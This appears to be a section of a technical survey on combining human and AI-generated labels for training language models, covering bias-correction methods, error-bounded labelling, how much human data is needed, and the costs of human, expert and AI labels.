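The variance formula explains why extra AI labels stop helping. In the length example, unlimited AI labels would reduce the standard error only from 1.6 to 1.5 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 double-labelled pairs. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, except in a special case, every correction of this kind that completely removes the bias has a similar lower limit on its error, set by the number of human labels.

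Their alternative is to remove only part of the bias when the correction is less certain than the bias is large. With unlimited AI labels, the best share to remove is:

a = bias² / (bias² + standard error²)

In the length example, the standard error with the best λ and unlimited AI labels is about 1.4 points. For a bias of 10 points, a is 0.98, so the correction should be almost complete. If the bias were only 1 point, a would be about one-third, because a full correction would add more random error than the bias it removed.

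Developers don't know the bias in advance, so ABC-Align estimates it from each batch during training. In one test, it came to rely almost entirely on AI labels when the judge was accurate, and on a mixture of AI and human labels when the judge was biased. Frankel and colleagues report that, on language models of up to 3 billion parameters, the method works better than earlier corrections when human labels are scarce.

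### A limit on the number of wrong labels

DDPO corrects the training loss but leaves the wrong labels in the dataset. A developer who wants to publish or reuse the data needs the labels themselves to be right. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) presents a method that limits the share of wrong labels. The developer chooses a maximum error rate, say 5%, and a confidence level, say 95%. The method then produces a dataset whose error rate stays within the limit with at least the chosen confidence.

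1. An AI labels every item and reports how uncertain it is.
2. Experts label a random sample.
3. For each possible uncertainty threshold, the method uses the sample to calculate a cautious upper estimate of the AI's errors below it, as a share of the whole dataset.
4. The threshold goes at the first point where this estimate exceeds 5%.
5. Experts label everything at or above the threshold, and the AI's labels stand for the rest.

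This is confidence-based routing with a threshold that depends on measured errors. The guarantee holds even if the AI's confidence is useless, but then experts have to label nearly everything. Candès and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on three sets of texts with existing expert labels.

| Task | Errors with GPT-4o alone | Expert labels saved | Errors with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
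| Stance of headlines on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% |

The last column gives a cautious error figure, since 95% of 1,000 repetitions had fewer errors. On global warming, using GPT-4o's label whenever its stated uncertainty was below 10% would have saved 62.5% of the expert labels, but with an error rate of 10.1%. On the news articles, a router trained to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet increased the saving to 41.6%.

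With GPT-4o alone, experts had to label 72% to 86% of the texts, whereas DDPO needed true labels for only 20% of its pairs. The guarantee also treats the expert's label as the truth, which makes less sense for preferences, where two careful people often disagree. It limits the number of wrong labels, but the remaining errors could share a bias. The random sample from step 2 has both expert and AI labels, so developers could also use it to check the direction of any such bias.

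## How much human data is enough, and what it costs

People labelled at most 2% of the curated pairs at Skywork, 6–7% of each dataset in RLTHF and 20% of the pairs in the tests of DDPO. Those shares reflect each project's budget and design, so a developer can't infer from them how much human data is enough. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, studied the question by replacing human data with synthetic data step by step until no human data was left.

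### Removing the last tenth

Ashok and May studied training examples rather than preference labels. Four of their datasets covered fact verification, in which a model decides whether a text supports a claim, and the other four covered answering questions about a text. For each human example, they gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the same text and three examples, and it wrote a new claim with its label or a new question with its answer. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on equal-sized mixtures of human and synthetic examples, varying the synthetic share, and tested it on human examples.

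The table gives the question-answering results as BLEU scores, which measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two columns come from a second experiment with 5,000 training examples and are averages of three runs.

| Dataset | All human | 90% synthetic | All synthetic | 5,000 examples, 125 of them human | 5,000 examples, all synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
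| CoQA | 47.9 | 44.5 | 18.2 | 38.4 | 19.1 |
| FairyTaleQA | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 | 36.9 | 28.4 |
| QAConv | 35.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 71.0 | 62.1 | 69.5 | 59.6 |

Replacing the first 90% of the human examples with model-written ones lowered scores by at most 3.4 points, and the score on ROPES rose. Replacing the last 10% lowered scores by between 4.6 and 26.3 points. Fact verification mostly followed the same pattern. In the second experiment, 125 human examples (2.5% of the data) improved the score in all 12 question-answering runs, but using 250 brought no consistent further gain. The pattern held when other models wrote the examples or were trained on them, but the results were unstable with only 1,000 training examples.

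The sharp drop disappeared when the test came from a dataset the model had not trained on. After training on two other datasets, accuracy on FEVER fell steadily from 83.0% with human examples to 78.9% when 75% of the examples were synthetic and 76.0% when all were. A few human examples may therefore mainly teach a model what the test's questions and answers look like. For example, GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers were longer than people's, and BLEU penalises wording that differs from the reference answer. If so, a developer would gain most from human examples that resemble what users will ask, and less from 125 examples from an old public dataset.

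### An exchange rate between human and synthetic examples

Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples it takes to match 200 human ones. They trained models on synthetic sets of different sizes and fitted a curve to the scores:

score = a₀ + a₁ × log(number of synthetic examples)

They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set and used the curve to find how many synthetic examples alone would give the same score. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the data raises the score by the same amount. If a doubling adds one point and 200 human examples also add one point, those 200 raise the score as much as another 1,000 synthetic examples for a developer who has 1,000, or another 10,000 for one who has 10,000.

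| Dataset | Synthetic examples that match 200 human ones (median) | Per human example |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 237 | 1.2 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairyTaleQA | 36,901 | 185 |

The last column also gives the break-even ratio of the price of a human example to that of a synthetic one. If a human example costs 100 times as much, it is worth buying for FairyTaleQA but not for the other three. (For WANLI, Ashok and May print a ratio of 73, apparently with the two prices swapped.) The larger figures are extrapolations. The mean for FairyTaleQA is 281,951, which the researchers take as a sign that synthetic data alone may never reach some scores. On FEVER, extra data of either kind soon stopped improving scores.

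GPT-3 wrote the "human" examples in WANLI, and crowdworkers reviewed them. The exchange rate on that dataset therefore compares reviewed model-written examples with unreviewed ones, although different models wrote the two sets.

### Preference data on a fixed budget

The closest test with preference data compares human and synthetic pairs at equal spending rather than in equal numbers. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by SFT and then DPO. It assumed that a human preference pair costs $1.30. A synthetic pair, including the conversation, both answers and the label, cost about $0.01 for helpfulness and $0.02 for summaries. For helpfulness, $400 bought 307 human pairs or about 39,000 synthetic ones.

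Human data never outperformed synthetic data at the same cost. Synthetic data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars, after which adding more helped little or made the models worse. On helpfulness, human pairs from HelpSteer3 beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but only with 10,000 pairs, which cost $13,000. On summaries, human data never matched the best synthetic result. Training on a small human set could even make a model worse. Qwen-2.5-7B won 41% of comparisons on summaries before training, 20% after training on 230 human pairs, and 42% after training on 6,000.

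The synthetic data contained new answers as well as new labels, and SFT trained the models to imitate the winning answers, so the result doesn't compare human and AI labels alone. An AI judge also scored the finished models, though it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as the two agreed with each other.

Banerjee and colleagues then spent $13,000 on mixtures, with 95% to 99% of the money going to human data. No mixture beat the better of the two pure sources on average. For Llama-3.1-8B on summaries, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, compared with 59% for human data and 72% for synthetic data. But every mixture contained at least 9,500 human pairs, so they didn't test adding a few hundred to a large synthetic set, where Ashok and May saw the largest effect.

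Other tests also found no benefit from simply pooling human and AI feedback. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee and colleagues at Google found that a policy trained on both won only 48% of comparisons with one trained on human feedback alone. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), Driss, Frick and colleagues trained reward models on 45,000 votes by Arena users, on 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash, or on both. Models trained on the plain mixture did no better than those trained on the human votes alone, and sometimes did worse.

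The reward model did best when Driss and colleagues gave each pair its own weight in the loss. Their method calculates how a small change in a pair's weight would affect the finished model's loss on a trusted target set, then raises or lowers the weight accordingly. The target set adds to the expense, since it held thousands of carefully labelled pairs in the main tests. In another test, the researchers used only 250 such pairs to set the weights and trained on the rest. At every budget tried, this gave a lower test loss than training on all the pairs. A small human set can therefore be more useful as a guide to the other data, as in DDPO, than as additional training data.

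### What a label costs

In 2023 Lee and colleagues estimated that comparing two summaries costs $0.67 with a human annotator and $0.06 with an AI judge. The human figure was based on reading 304 words at $0.11 per 50 words. The AI figure covered two judgments per pair, one for each order of the summaries. Neither figure included the cost of training annotators or setting up the judge, and expert annotators would have cost more.

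AI judging has become much cheaper. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that, at 2026 commercial rates, 32 verdicts from the open model Qwen3-32B cost about one cent per helpfulness pair, or $0.0003 per verdict. Judging made up 98.5% of the synthetic data's cost, and writing the conversations made up the rest. A larger proprietary judge could cost more.

Crowdworker prices depend on the task. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, labeling a comment cost $0.083 with people recruited on Prolific and $0.001 with GPT-5.2. Skywork paid $0.10 to $0.70 for a preference label. Banerjee and colleagues used a figure of $1.30, which is an estimate based on crowdworker costs in a 2022 study rather than a current quote.

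The price per example can also understate the cost of usable data. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had crowdworkers judge whether "they" referred to one person or several, at $0.41 per example. The researchers had to pay everyone but used only the reliable workers' answers, which raised the cost to $0.93 per usable example. Local students cost $0.69 per example, but they were cheaper per usable example because the researchers had recruited them carefully.

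Experts cost far more. *JudgmentBench* (2026) values the time of 51 lawyers at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on where they worked. Their 3,069 scores and comparisons came to $48,500, or about $16 each. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. At $500 an hour, a six-minute comparison would cost $50. In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), an expert review of one research proposal costs an estimated $54.90, and an AI comparison of two proposals costs $0.0046. Comparing every pair among 30 proposals takes 435 AI comparisons and costs about $2, while 30 expert reviews cost $1,647.

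### The cost of a mixed pipeline

The total cost of a mixed pipeline is:

cost = human labels × price + AI labels × price + retraining + quality control

Suppose a developer needs labels for 100,000 preference pairs, and a human label costs $1 and an AI label $0.01. Having humans label every pair would cost $100,000. Having an AI label every pair and humans also label 6% of them, the share in RLTHF's simulated test, would cost $7,000 ($1,000 for the AI labels and $6,000 for the human labels), excluding retraining and quality control.

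The next table uses different prices for a human label. The last column assumes six rounds of corrections, each adding $500 to retrain the reward model and choose the next pairs.

| Price of a human label | Human labels for all pairs | AI labels for all, human labels for 6% | The same, with six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $10,000 | $1,600 | $4,600 |
| $1 | $100,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| $16 | $1,600,000 | $97,000 | $100,000 |

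If labels cost 10 cents each, the rounds cost more than all the labels, and the saving falls from 84% to 54%. If experts cost $16 per comparison, the rounds and the price of the AI judge hardly affect the total cost. A judge that cost ten times as much would add $9,000, which the developer would recover if the judge's better labels saved the experts about 560 of their 6,000 comparisons.

If each round also uses new answers from the latest policy, as at Meta, the labelling costs recur too. At $1 per human label and $0.01 per AI label, five rounds of 100,000 new pairs each would cost $35,000 with the mixed pipeline and $500,000 with human labels alone.

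Quality control can more than double the cost of human labels. If the developer has to discard as many answers as in the pronoun study, 6,000 usable labels cost about $13,700 at $1 per label collected. Paying more per label can still be worthwhile, since with search and AI tools, Skywork's annotators produced labels that were much more useful.

The share of human labels is the most uncertain number in the calculation. To guarantee a maximum error rate with GPT-4o, Candès and colleagues needed expert labels for 72% to 86% of the texts. At $1 a label, a share that high would raise the mixed pipeline's cost from $7,000 to between $73,000 and $87,000. The $7,000 would buy 106,000 labels, but no experiment with live annotators has shown that these would be as useful as 100,000 human labels.

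### Full labels or cheaper comparisons

Developers also have to choose which kind of human judgement to buy. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, consider a researcher who wants to estimate a statistic, such as how strongly words like "maybe" are associated with politeness in online requests. Two AI models have already guessed every request's politeness score at no cost. A person can either supply the true score, which is expensive, or say which of the two guesses is closer, which is cheap. If a comparison costs 1 and a full label costs ρ, the budget B limits the researcher to:

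ρ × full labels + comparisons ≤ B

With a budget of 1,000 and a ρ of 10, the researcher could buy 100 full labels, or 60 full labels and 400 comparisons.

Comparisons alone are not enough, however many are collected, because they can't reveal an error that both AI models share. Suppose the models guess 15 and 18 for a request. A person will choose 15 whether the true score is 14 or 5, because 15 is the closer guess for any score below 16.5. Dong and colleagues prove that the variance of their estimate grows without limit as the share of full labels approaches zero, if a full label contains relevant information that a comparison lacks.

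Comparisons can still deserve part of the budget. When the researcher assigns labels at random, the best split includes some comparisons if:

ρ > extra information from a full label / extra information from a comparison

"Extra" here means beyond what the AI guesses already provide. If a full label adds eight units of information and a comparison adds two, the ratio is 4. At a ρ of 10, which is above 4, the researcher should therefore buy some comparisons. The method of Dong and colleagues estimates these quantities from a first batch of full labels, then calculates the best split. A more elaborate version also selects which requests get which kind of label.

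In a test on 5,512 requests from Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, both versions gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on full labels. But the researchers worked out the comparisons from existing human scores, so their simulated annotators always picked the closer guess. The budget also left out the 1,000 full labels in the first batch, which would be a large expense if each cost 100 times as much as a comparison.

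Their proof covers statistical estimates, not fine-tuning, but preference pairs have a similar gap. If two answers both name the wrong South African president, a preference label records only which answer is better. A person who writes in the right name, as Llama 3's annotators could when editing an answer, supplies information that no number of comparisons between those two answers would provide.
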